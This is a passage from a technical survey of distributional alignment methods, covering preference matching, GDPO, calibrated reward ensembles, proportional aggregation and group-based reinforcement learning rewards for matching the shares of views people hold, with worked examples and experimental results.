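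For an assistant, Jo's most important observation may be that the model's replies did not visibly change after training on OpinionQA. Two of the eight questions asked for the model's thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare. Those replies should have changed if learning the public's answer shares had changed the views the model expressed in prose. But Jo read them only for general trends and did not count how many took each side, so a moderate shift could have gone unnoticed. Dierking and colleagues found that multiple-choice training changed what a model wrote in prose, but they trained it toward one side of each question. None of these studies measured the shares of views in a trained model's free-text replies, so it is unknown whether training on a mixture of views would carry over in the same way.

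## Can pairwise preferences train a model toward a distribution?

Surveys cover only a small part of what people ask an assistant, and most alignment data are comparisons of two responses. If a question has two possible answers, comparisons are as informative as a survey. For example, if 60% of a town's residents prefer "close the street" to "keep it open", then 60% want it closed. With three or more answers, votes on pairs don't determine how many people hold each view, no matter how many votes a developer collects. A method that trains on comparisons therefore has to make an assumption about the missing information, get it from another source, or match something other than the shares of views.

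### What comparisons leave out

Suppose the residents have three options: close the street (A), close it at weekends (B) or keep it open (C). In one town, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another town, all six possible rankings are equally common.

| | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | Prefer A to C | First choices (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
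| All six rankings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The two towns' votes are identical, so any method that uses only the votes has the same target model in both. A model that gives each answer a third of the time matches the second town exactly. In the first town, its total variation distance is 0.33, and a third of its answers recommend weekend closure, which is nobody's first choice.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no procedure for turning pairwise votes into a policy can always give each response a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first, because populations with different first choices can produce the same votes.

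Real datasets usually contain even less information. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) write in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that developers typically reduce several annotators' votes to the majority's choice, so a 51/49 split produces the same label as a 99/1 split.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption. The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists, so that the share of people who would pick response $y$ out of all the responses is

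$$P(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

This formula is known as the *softmax* of the scores. If the assumption holds, the votes do determine the first choices, and the remaining task is to train a policy whose probabilities equal the softmax. In place of the KL penalty, which generally misses that target, Xiao and colleagues looked for a term $R$ to add to the score that depends only on the probability the policy gives to a response. Training then maximises

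$$\sum_i \pi_i \big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big).$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so at the optimum a little extra probability has to be worth the same for every response. Otherwise, moving some from one response to another would improve the total. The derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ must therefore equal the same constant $c$:

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = c.$$

We want the solution to be the softmax, which means $r_i = \log \pi_i + \log Z$, where $Z$ is the sum in the denominator. Substituting this gives

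$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + c - \log Z.$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating both sides and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Neither constant affects the result. $C_1$ adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, and $C_2/\pi$ contributes $C_2$ times the number of responses. The remaining terms are the expected score and the policy's entropy, $-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$. Maximizing their sum favors both high-scoring responses and variety, and produces the softmax.

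Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning, but developers usually adjust their weight to get the best performance. Here the weight has to be exactly 1, because a smaller one exaggerates majorities, just as a small KL weight does. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the weight, so the reward model has to get the size of the gaps between scores right as well as their order. The reward models that Dierking and colleagues trained on simulated disagreement did not get both right.

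The Plackett-Luce assumption can also fail. In the town with two opposed camps, every pairwise vote splits 50/50, so the fitted scores are equal and the optimal model gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

A further problem is that a view can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model can output two equally good wordings of "close it" and one of "keep it open". Each wording of "close it" beats "keep it open" by 60 to 40, and the two wordings tie with each other. The Bradley-Terry model fits these votes perfectly, with values of $e^r$ of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The softmax probabilities are then 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, so 75% of the model's responses favor closure, although only 60% of residents want it. With ten wordings of "close it", the figure would be 94%. Preference matching sets the share of each response, so the share of a view depends on how many responses express it.

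### Preference matching on text

The number of possible responses also probably explains the gibberish that OPT-1.3B produced in the first attempt at preference matching. The model's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. The softmax gives every string some probability, so the meaningless strings can have a higher total probability than the sensible ones.

Xiao and colleagues fixed this with a conditional version. It applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and it keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. At the optimum, responses above the threshold have probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, so they keep their softmax proportions relative to one another. Responses below it have probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}$, which keeps gibberish rare because the reference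 model hardly ever produces it.

The thresholds in the experiments were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Almost no complete response has a probability as high as 0.1. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.2, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-70}$. The researchers therefore probably applied the threshold to individual tokens. If so, their proof doesn't directly cover the experiments, because it concerns complete responses.

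They trained reward models on a public dataset of 112,000 human comparisons, then trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with both methods. To measure the match, they sampled two responses to each test prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for the pair with those implied by the reward model. The table shows the results at a weight of 1, which the theory requires, and a threshold of 0.3.

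| | Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | Llama-2-7B, preference matching | OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | OPT-1.3B, preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reward model | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.64 | 7.94 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| Average length | 108 | 254 | 89 | 257 |

The divergence fell by 29% for Llama, though its text became slightly less fluent. The paper's main reported drop for OPT is 41%, but that run multiplied all scores by ten, which also makes the target much more lopsided. At the theoretically correct weight, the best of the three thresholds lowered OPT's divergence by 24%.

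Even after the improvement, the match is poor. A policy would score a divergence of 1.57 if it always chose the response in a pair that the reward model gave a 21% chance. Response length may be part of the reason. Each additional token lowers a response's probability, so two responses of different lengths can differ enormously in probability, regardless of which one people prefer.

The entropy results are also surprising, since the method rewards entropy but produced less of it than standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the conditional version concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold. The replies also more than doubled in length, perhaps because the entropy term adds up over tokens, which favours long replies.

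The larger limitation for distributional alignment is that the measure compares the policy with the reward model, not with people. A perfect score would show that training had reproduced the reward model's preferences. The experiments didn't test whether those preferences match the shares of people who hold each view.

### Choosing a belief before writing the reply

A different approach is to separate the choice of a view from its wording. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, introduced *Group Distributional Preference Optimization* (GDPO), in which the model first writes a *belief*, a short statement of a position, and then a reply that expresses it. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

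$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\, p(y \mid b, x),$$

where $b$ runs over the possible beliefs. Because the target applies to beliefs, having many ways to word a view does not increase its share.

To train a model to match the town that splits 60/40, the developer first sets the target shares, usually by counting how many people hold each belief. Each belief has its own special token, followed by a few words of description. A *calibration loss* penalises the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for these tokens and the 60/40 target, and the usual next-token loss teaches the model to write the description.

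The rest of the objective is a DPO loss on pairs of replies, with the belief included in the context. After the belief "close it", the loss favours a reply that argues for closure over one that argues against it, and after "keep it open" it favours the reverse. In ordinary DPO, both pairs have the same prompt and push the model in opposite directions. Adding the belief puts the two preferences in different contexts, so they no longer conflict. Given a new question, the trained model samples a belief and continues with a matching reply.

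To test this on opinions, Yao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn questions from GlobalOpinionQA into small talk and write a reply for each answer option. They used 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. For each training pair, they drew the preferred answer in proportion to the country's survey shares and the rejected one at random from the other options. They mapped the answers to six belief tokens and trained two small, old models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, separately for each country. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's belief shares and the target (lower is better).

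| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GDPO matched the distribution most closely in every case. DPO started from the supervised model and made its match much worse. During DPO training, the model increasingly favoured the preferred reply when that reply expressed the most common belief, but moved further toward the rejected reply when the preferred one expressed the least common belief.

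Yao and colleagues attribute this to conflicting pairs that cancel each other out, but the formula for the optimum suggests a more specific reason. Supervised fine-tuning has already moved the reference model toward the population's shares, and DPO then applies the same majority preference again. With a reference model at 60/40 and a KL weight of 0.1, the value used in these experiments, the odds at the optimum are $1.5 \times 1.5^{10}$, or about 86 to 1. A larger weight would have given DPO a fairer test, but even at a weight of 1, the optimum would be 69/31 rather than 60/40.

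The way the researchers built their pairs also suits preference matching. If 30% of people choose one answer and 10% another, the first is preferred to the second in three quarters of the pairs that contain both. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same proportion when $e^r$ is proportional to an answer's share, so the softmax of the scores would recover the survey results. Yao and colleagues did not include preference matching among their baselines, however, and annotators' real comparisons may not follow this pattern.

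In an experiment that used each part of GDPO's loss separately, the calibration loss brought the belief shares much closer to the target, while the DPO loss was ineffective. GDPO therefore matches a distribution in much the same way as training on survey shares does. The pairwise preferences teach the model to write a reply that suits a given belief.

That second step was unreliable in these models. GPT-4o judged that 57 to 59% of Pythia's replies expressed the belief written before them after GDPO, compared with 39 to 47% after DPO. The distances in the table apply to the belief tokens, so the distribution of views in the replies could be quite different. Larger models' replies would probably match their stated beliefs more often. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to new questions, because the test examples came from the same set of survey questions as the training examples,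 and Yao and colleagues do not say whether they kept all paraphrases of a question in the same split.

A second test used Amazon reviews of 692 films. The model read a film's title, genre and plot, chose a rating from 1 to 5 as its belief and wrote a review to fit. The target was the film's actual distribution of ratings. For both models, GDPO again matched the target most closely and produced the most consistent text of the three methods. This is better evidence than the opinion test in one respect, because people wrote the Amazon reviews. The consistency check was coarse, however. GPT-4o mini identified a review's exact rating with only 70% accuracy, so the researchers merged the ratings into three classes, which raised the accuracy to 88%.

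The main obstacle to using GDPO more widely is that most preference data don't include the beliefs behind the preferences. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the statements behind 300 pairs from a dataset about helpful and harmless replies, and GPT-4 reduced these statements to 23. One was that a reply should not promote illegal or harmful activities. Such statements describe what makes a good reply, so counting how often annotators agree with them would not show how a population divides on a question such as whether to close a street.

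### Keeping disagreement in the reward

GDPO needs someone to specify the beliefs in advance. Other methods look for disagreement in the comparisons and replace the single score with something that can represent that disagreement.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) estimates a distribution of scores for each response. It addresses *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging. For our residents, "close it" might get a high score from 60% and a low score from 40%, and a single average would hide the difference. A developer can use the spread to detect disagreement or to train the model more cautiously, for example by favouring replies that few people strongly dislike. But cautious training could also lead a model to give the same inoffensive answer every time, because it doesn't require the model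 to express each view in proportion to how many people hold it. The paper also leaves open when the estimated distributions are accurate.

The word "distributional" has another meaning in Alignment via Optimal Transport, a 2024 method. It compares the distributions of rewards for preferred and rejected responses, and trains the model so that the preferred responses have higher rewards across the whole range. It does not train the model to match the share of people who hold each view.

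Halpern and colleagues use an ensemble of reward functions, each with a weight. For our residents, one function with a weight of 0.6 might score closing the street higher, and another with a weight of 0.4 might score keeping it open higher. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The developer trains a separate policy on each reward function and, when a user asks a question, picks one at random according to the weights.

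This has two advantages over preference matching. Adding more wordings of "close it" doesn't raise that answer's share, because the weight is assigned to the policy. Using the same policy for a whole conversation also makes the assistant less likely to change sides.

However, the method matches votes on pairs, so it still cannot distinguish the two towns with three options. An ensemble with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A is perfectly calibrated for both towns, and so is an ensemble with all six rankings. The first ensemble would never recommend weekend closure, while the second would recommend it a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover first choices and aim only to find an ensemble that fits the votes.

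They prove that finding a perfect ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with known votes. But an approximate ensemble can be small, because the number of reward functions needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. In practice, they train one reward model on the vote shares, train each new one on the remaining errors, and readjust all the weights after each addition.

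The experiments used reward models based on Llama 3 8B and four datasets with several judgments for each pair. The judgments came from human annotators in three datasets and from model-based scores in the fourth. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models predicted the judgments better than any single function that only picks a winner for each pair. Adding more than about six models brought little improvement.

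That baseline is easy to beat. A function that only picks winners in effect predicts a unanimous vote, so its squared error on a 60/40 pair is at least 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can predict 60/40 directly. Halpern and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that the order of the scores largely determines what a policy learns, but they did not train any policies. To check that the reward models favored different responses, they had each one rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, but this doesn't show how often a mixture of trained policies would express each view.

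### Limiting how far a group can be under-represented

Kim and colleagues accept that votes cannot reveal first choices and work with what the votes rule out. Anyone whose first choice is response $i$ will vote for it against every alternative. The share of such people, $w_i$, therefore can't exceed the response's worst result in any comparison, which they call $u_i$. Their policy gives each response a probability in proportion to this upper limit:

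$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the town that splits 60/40 over two options, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy matches the residents exactly. In both towns with three options, every limit is 0.5, so the policy gives each answer a third of the time. If half the residents most want the street closed, the policy gives their answer two thirds as often as it should.

No method could guarantee every group more than two thirds of its share from those votes. The votes are consistent with half the town ranking one option first and the other half ranking another first, whichever two of the three options those are. Any method must give some option a third of the probability or less, and if that option is the first choice of half the town, those people get at most two thirds of their share. In general, the policy guarantees every group at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its share, and a developer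 can calculate this number from the votes.

This method gives each group of annotators with the same first choice influence roughly in proportion to its size. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its other preferences. A group that makes up 30% of the annotators can never raise its favourite above 65% this way, and the limit is often lower. But proportional influence conflicts with always choosing a response that wins every comparison, so Kim and colleagues add a parameter that lets developers move gradually from one goal to the other.

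A test of the method used 100,000 comparisons sampled from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The score is the fraction that the worst-served group gets of its proper share, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that at least one group gets nothing. The new method scored 0.49, while RLHF scored 0 because it always recommended the same film. But people preferred RLHF's recommendation to a random film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the new method's.

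The results for language models are much weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on simulated preferences among ten colours. With their method, the worst-served group got 8.8% of its share, and with DPO it got almost nothing. Both did worse than a model that ignored the preferences and named each colour equally often, which would give every group at least 10% of its share. On a set of general prompts, where GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into groups, their method scored 0.50 and DPO 0.38 when the groups preferred different styles, and 0.14 and 0.13 when they preferred different levels of expertise. Kim and colleagues call these findings initial evidence and note that measuring such shares in a language model's replies is still an open problem.

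Halpern and colleagues suggest asking annotators to rank several responses or pick the best of them, which could recover the first choices that more pairwise comparisons would not. If everyone picks from a list that covers all the views, counting the picks gives the target shares directly, and a developer can train on them with the same loss as for survey answers.

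## How can reinforcement learning reward a set of answers instead of each answer?

The loss for training on survey shares is computed from the model's probability for each answer, which is easy to read off when the answer is a single letter. But an assistant usually answers in prose, and a developer can't add up the probabilities of every possible reply in favour of closing a street to cars. The developer can instead sample several replies, sort them by view and count them. Reinforcement learning can use these counts if the reward for each reply depends on how many of the other sampled replies express the same view.

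Most of these methods build on *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm commonly used to train models on mathematics and code. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, called a *rollout group*, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Normally each score depends on one response alone, so the expected reward is linear in the policy, and a mixture of responses can't earn a higher expected reward than the best single response.

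### Turning a divergence into a reward

MaD-RL, a September 2026 method by Kulkarni and colleagues at Meta, keeps GRPO and changes the score. Let $h_i$ be the target share of category $i$, $p_i$ the share of the model's responses that fall into it, and $D$ a measure of the distance between the two sets of shares. Training can't set $p_i$ directly, but it can estimate from samples how $p_i$ changes with the model's parameters:

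$$\nabla p_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is in category } i\}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

In other words, making the sampled responses in a category more likely raises that category's share. The chain rule then gives the direction that reduces $D$:

$$-\nabla D = \sum_i r_i\, \nabla p_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_{c(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad r_i = -\frac{\partial D}{\partial p_i},$$

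where $c(y)$ is the category of response $y$. The last expectation is the ordinary reinforcement-learning update with $r$ as the reward. Each response should therefore receive the negative derivative of the divergence with respect to its category's share. Adding a constant to every category's reward makes no difference on average, because the shares always sum to one, so Kulkarni and colleagues choose constants that make every reward zero when the shares match.

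Suppose 60% of a town's residents want the street closed, and seven of a group's eight replies are "close it" and one is "keep it open". The group's shares are 0.875 and 0.125, and the rewards are as follows:

| Divergence | Reward | "Close it" | "Keep it open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (halved) | $h_i - p_i$ | −0.275 | +0.275 |
| KL, humans to model (forward) | $h_i/p_i - 1$ | −0.31 | +2.2 |
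| KL, model to humans (reverse) | $\log h_i - \log p_i$ | −0.38 | +1.16 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{h_i + p_i}{2p_i}$ | −0.09 | +0.37 |

All four favour the under-represented answer, but by different amounts. As a wanted answer becomes rarer, its forward-KL reward grows without limit, but its squared-distance reward never exceeds its target share.

On a question with only two answers, most of these differences disappear when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as MaD-RL does. If a group has two distinct scores, the result depends only on which score is higher and how many responses have it. In the example, all four rewards become about −0.38 and +2.65. The division also discards the size of the error. A 5/3 split is as close to 60/40 as eight responses can get, but it still produces a large correction. The choice of divergence matters more with three or more categories,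 or when the score includes another term, such as correctness.

Rewards of this kind also change the role of the KL penalty. In RLHF, a small penalty weight $\lambda$ lets the reward exaggerate the majority, but here a small weight improves the match because the reward vanishes at the target. With the reverse-KL reward, the optimal shares are proportional to

$$h_i^{\,1/(1+\lambda)}\; p_{\text{ref},i}^{\,\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

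If the reference model answers "close it" 90% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the optimum is to give that answer about 64% of the time. With scores learned from the residents' pairwise preferences and the same $\lambda$, the optimum would be 99.8%.

Earlier work used versions of two of these rewards. GAPO (Anschel and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared-distance reward with an even split over the valid answers as its target. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) derives the reverse-KL reward by treating training as a game between the model and a target distribution that adapts to it. If the goal is variety, the best target puts more weight on answers that the model rarely gives, and the model's reward becomes the negative logarithm of an answer's share. If the goal is to match a chosen distribution, the reward is $\log h_i - \log p_i$,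 as in the table. However, the paper's experiments with language models rewarded agreement between a model's answers, which suits questions with one correct answer but would narrow the range of views a model expresses.

### Answers missing from the group

A model can be far from the target and still get no signal. If it answers "close it" 98% of the time, the probability that all eight replies in a group are "close it" is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. Every reply in such a group has the same squared-distance reward, −0.4, so subtracting the group average leaves zero. The other groups push the model in the right direction, but they become rarer as the model becomes more lopsided. At 99.9%, only about one group in 125 contains a "keep it open" reply. Larger groups help, but at 98% even groups of 32 contain only "close it" replies about half of the time.

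This is why Kulkarni and colleagues began with a *warm start*, a short round of supervised fine-tuning that makes every category likely enough to appear in samples. Their test categories were languages, and without a warm start the model wrote almost all of its mathematics in English and almost all of its code in Python. They fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages and picked the version that covered the languages best, because the most accurate version used one language for everything. In some later runs, a language they wanted still fell to less than 2% of responses. A developer matching opinions would similarly need example replies for every view before the counting could begin.

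A small minority can disappear even after a good warm start. For example, if a two-answer question has a target of 90/10 and each group has eight replies, a group with one minority reply has a minority share of 12.5%. That is above the target, so training makes the minority reply less likely. A group with no minority reply provides no training signal. No group raises the minority's share, and all four rewards drive it toward zero. The same happens whenever the target share is below one divided by the group size, so an answer that 5% of people give would need groups of more than 20. The MaD-RL experiments did not test this case, because the smallest nonzero target share was 20% and the groups had at least 16 replies.

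MaD-RL can also pool the counts over several prompts, which makes small shares measurable. But pooling controls only the overall mix. If two questions both have a 50/50 target, a model could always say yes to one and no to the other and still match the pooled target.

### Bias from small groups

The reward formulas use the model's true shares, but training can only estimate them from a small group of responses. One source of error is that each response is included in the estimate for its own view. *Sample What You Say* (2026), by Arabi, Smith and Yadav, criticizes GAPO for this, and the criticism also applies to MaD-RL. In the 7/1 group, the estimated share for the "keep it open" response's view is one in eight, although none of the other seven responses agrees with it. Counting only the other responses would raise its squared-distance reward from 0.275 to 0.4 and make the estimate of the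 model's share correct on average.

The KL and Jensen-Shannon rewards are also biased when an answer's share is estimated from a small group, because the average of a nonlinear function of an estimate generally differs from the function of the average. When the model says "keep it open" 2% of the time, the forward-KL reward should be 0.4/0.02 − 1 = 19. But in a group of eight, a reply with that answer always has an estimated share of at least 1/8, so its reward is at most 2.2 and averages about 2.0. Small groups therefore remove most of the extra reward that forward KL is supposed to give rare answers.

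Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, analyse rewards that contain the logarithm of a share estimated from $K$ responses. The estimated logarithm is too low on average, by approximately

$$\frac{1-p}{2Kp}.$$

The error is larger for rarer answers. With 16 responses, it is 0.03 for an answer with a true share of 50% and 0.28 for one with a true share of 10%. Rewards that are polynomials in the shares, such as the squared-distance reward, provably have unbiased estimates. For logarithms, even the best possible estimator has an error of order $1/K^2$. One proposed remedy is to replace the logarithm of each count with a value from a table computed in advance, which adds no computation during training.

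GRPO adds another bias when it subtracts the group's average. The subtraction is harmless if each score depends on one response alone, and according to Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, GAPO's paper argues that it remains harmless for rewards based on counts. They prove that it does not. An extra "close it" lowers the scores of the other replies that say "close it", which lowers the average that GRPO subtracts, so a reply gains credit for making the others score worse. In a group of $K$, the expected update follows

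$$\text{own reward} + \alpha \times \text{effect on the rest of the group}, \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{K-1},$$

while maximising the group's average reward requires $\alpha = +1$.

The main example rewards each reply with twice the target share of its answer, minus the fraction of the other replies that give the same answer. The expected average of this reward is highest when the model matches the target. Suppose the target is 60% "close it" and 40% "keep it open", and a group of eight replies splits 5 to 3. Each "close it" scores 1.2 − 4/7 = 0.63, and each "keep it open" scores 0.8 − 2/7 = 0.51. GRPO therefore raises the probability of "close it", although its 62.5% share of the group is already above the target.

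Gao and colleagues correct this with Team-GRPO, which credits each reply with the change it makes to the group's average. Removing a "close it" reply raises the average from 0.586 to 0.600, and removing a "keep it open" reply lowers it to 0.562, so Team-GRPO makes "keep it open" more likely.

This bias is smaller in MaD-RL because its reward is a derivative, which already accounts for the effect on the rest of the group. The table shows the share of "close it" at which training would settle if the target were 60%. The last column applies Gao and colleagues' identity to MaD-RL's squared-distance reward. Both columns assume that GRPO subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

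| Group size | Gao and colleagues' reward with GRPO | MaD-RL's squared-distance reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% |
| 8 | 73% | 63% |
| 16 | 71% | 61% |

### Matching a mix of languages

Kulkarni and colleagues tested MaD-RL on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using categories that are easy to recognise. The model wrote solutions to mathematics problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and solutions to programming problems in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target split the responses evenly across all five languages. The other, which they call peaked, split them evenly across three, excluding English and Chinese for mathematics and Python and C++ for programming.

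The researchers chose these targets themselves rather than taking them from measured human views, and they used the same target for every prompt in a run. The experiments therefore show whether training can hold a model to a specified mix of answers, which is simpler than learning how people divide on each of many questions.

Training on correctness alone did not preserve the mix of languages. The models were close to an even split after the warm start, but moved toward Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on the harder MATH problems and Python on the programming problems. According to Huang and colleagues, who analysed training on a model's own samples, an ideal update with right-or-wrong rewards would preserve the relative shares of the correct answers, and noise causes some of the drift in practice. Here the model was also more accurate in some languages than in others, so the reward favoured those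 languages.

The next table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the peaked target (lower is better) and the accuracy on new problems. The MaD-RL accuracies are ranges over the four rewards and both targets.

| | GSM8K | MATH | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, reverse-KL reward | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0059 |
| Divergence, squared-distance reward | 0.0218 | 0.0291 | 0.0949 |
| Accuracy, MaD-RL | 80.2–84.0% | 38.1–45.4% | 31.7–35.2% |
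| Accuracy, correctness only | 86.7% | 46.7% | 37.9% |

An even split over all five languages would have a divergence of 0.164 from the peaked target, so the reverse-KL runs matched that target closely. On the even target, every MaD-RL run did better than the best correctness-only run, but the models were already near that target when training began. The peaked target is the stronger test because the models had to change their distributions to match it.

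Squared distance did worst on the peaked target, probably because its penalty for excluded languages fades as they become rare. These languages have a target share of zero, so the reward for each is minus its current share. The forward-KL reward stays at −1, and the reverse-KL penalty would be infinite if small positive values didn't replace the zeros. The rest of the ranking is uncertain, because the weight given to correctness affected the fit about as much as the choice of divergence did, and forward KL did best in a separate test.

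MaD-RL was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than correctness-only training. Some of that loss comes from answering in the model's weaker languages, but the experiments can't separate this from a general loss of ability. MaD-RL's accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher than the warm-started model's.

The separate test asked questions such as "Name one of the five oceans", where every listed option is correct, so it measured distribution matching separately from correctness. The researchers evaluated the models on eight topics left out of training. For the even target, the divergence on new topics was between 0.047 and 0.090, compared with about 0.017 from sampling noise alone. The peaked target excluded the first two options in alphabetical order. The divergence from it was between 0.020 and 0.071 on the training topics, but rose to between 0.147 and 0.200 on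 new topics. Ignoring the target and spreading answers evenly would give a divergence of about 0.164, and only forward KL did better. The models had mostly learned which answers to avoid rather than the alphabetical rule. This is discouraging for opinions, where the right mix also differs from question to question, although people's views are less arbitrary than an alphabetical rule and the model already has some knowledge of them.

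### A test on survey answers

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to match the measured share of people in each country who chose each answer to questions in GlobalOpinionQA. They prompted the model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, using one letter. They trained it on 32,372 question-country pairs and tested it on 1,154 pairs from 510 new questions. The table shows the sum of the squared differences between the model's shares and the human shares. If the model's shares are off by 20 percentage points on a two-answer question, the sum is 0.08. The untrained model's average was 0.197.

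| Responses per group | GRPO | Witness reward with GRPO's subtraction | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.491 | same as GRPO | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

With two responses per group, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, as the theory predicts. On 97% of the test pairs, at least 90% of its samples agreed. Larger groups reduced its error to only slightly below the untrained model's. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GAPO does, gave no improvement.

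The *witness reward*, from *Sample What You Say*, is the target share of an answer minus the fraction of the other responses that give it. It is the closest of these to MaD-RL's squared-distance reward. With eight responses it did as well as Team-GRPO, so a developer who can sample larger groups may not need the full correction. *Sample What You Say* uses it to train models to sample from distributions that they can already state, including distributions of opinions, so the training needs no survey data. The paper reports that one to three GPU-hours of training improved sampling substantially and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

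These results show that reinforcement learning on groups of answers can teach a model the share of people who give each answer, and that some of the learning carries over to new questions. They don't show that it works better than training directly on the shares, because Gao and colleagues did not compare their methods with the cross-entropy loss, which can use the exact probabilities of the answer letters and needs no samples. Reinforcement learning should be more useful when a developer has to read a whole reply to know which view it expresses, but the result then also depends on reliably sorting free-text replies by view.

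### When probability follows reward

Several other methods aim to make an answer's probability depend on its reward instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring answer. Sinha and colleagues do this with *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each reward by the answer's share of the group. If answer $i$ has a reward of $r_i$, training on average changes its logit at the rate

$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k,$$

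which is zero when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. With rewards of 0.6 for "close it" and 0.4 for "keep it open", the model settles at 60/40.

If the rewards are the human shares, this is the forward-KL version of MaD-RL, apart from a constant. The rate of change also becomes $h_i - p_i$, the same step that the cross-entropy loss takes on survey answers. All three methods agree because they minimise the KL divergence from humans to model. But if the rewards measure something else, the probabilities end up proportional to that instead. Two replies with quality ratings of 8 and 7 would get probabilities of 53% and 47%, whatever share of people held each view.

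Sinha and colleagues designed their method to find many good solutions and tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have many valid answers. On its three tasks, their method recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid answers, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. Finding more answers is useful there, but rewarding all reasonable opinions equally would split the model's answers evenly among them. The results also depend on group size. On one task, groups of four recovered 18% of the valid answers and groups of 16 recovered up to 44%, but groups of 32 recovered at most 35%. Larger groups give more accurate estimates of the shares, but the reward for a rare answer can also be much larger, which can make training unstable.

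FlowRL, a 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues, trains toward the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective in RLHF but uses a different loss, which penalises the squared gap between the current and desired log-probability of each sampled response. This loss may keep more variety during training. At the optimum, with a uniform reference model and two responses with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the mix is 55/45 when the KL penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 1 and 88/12 when it is 0.1.

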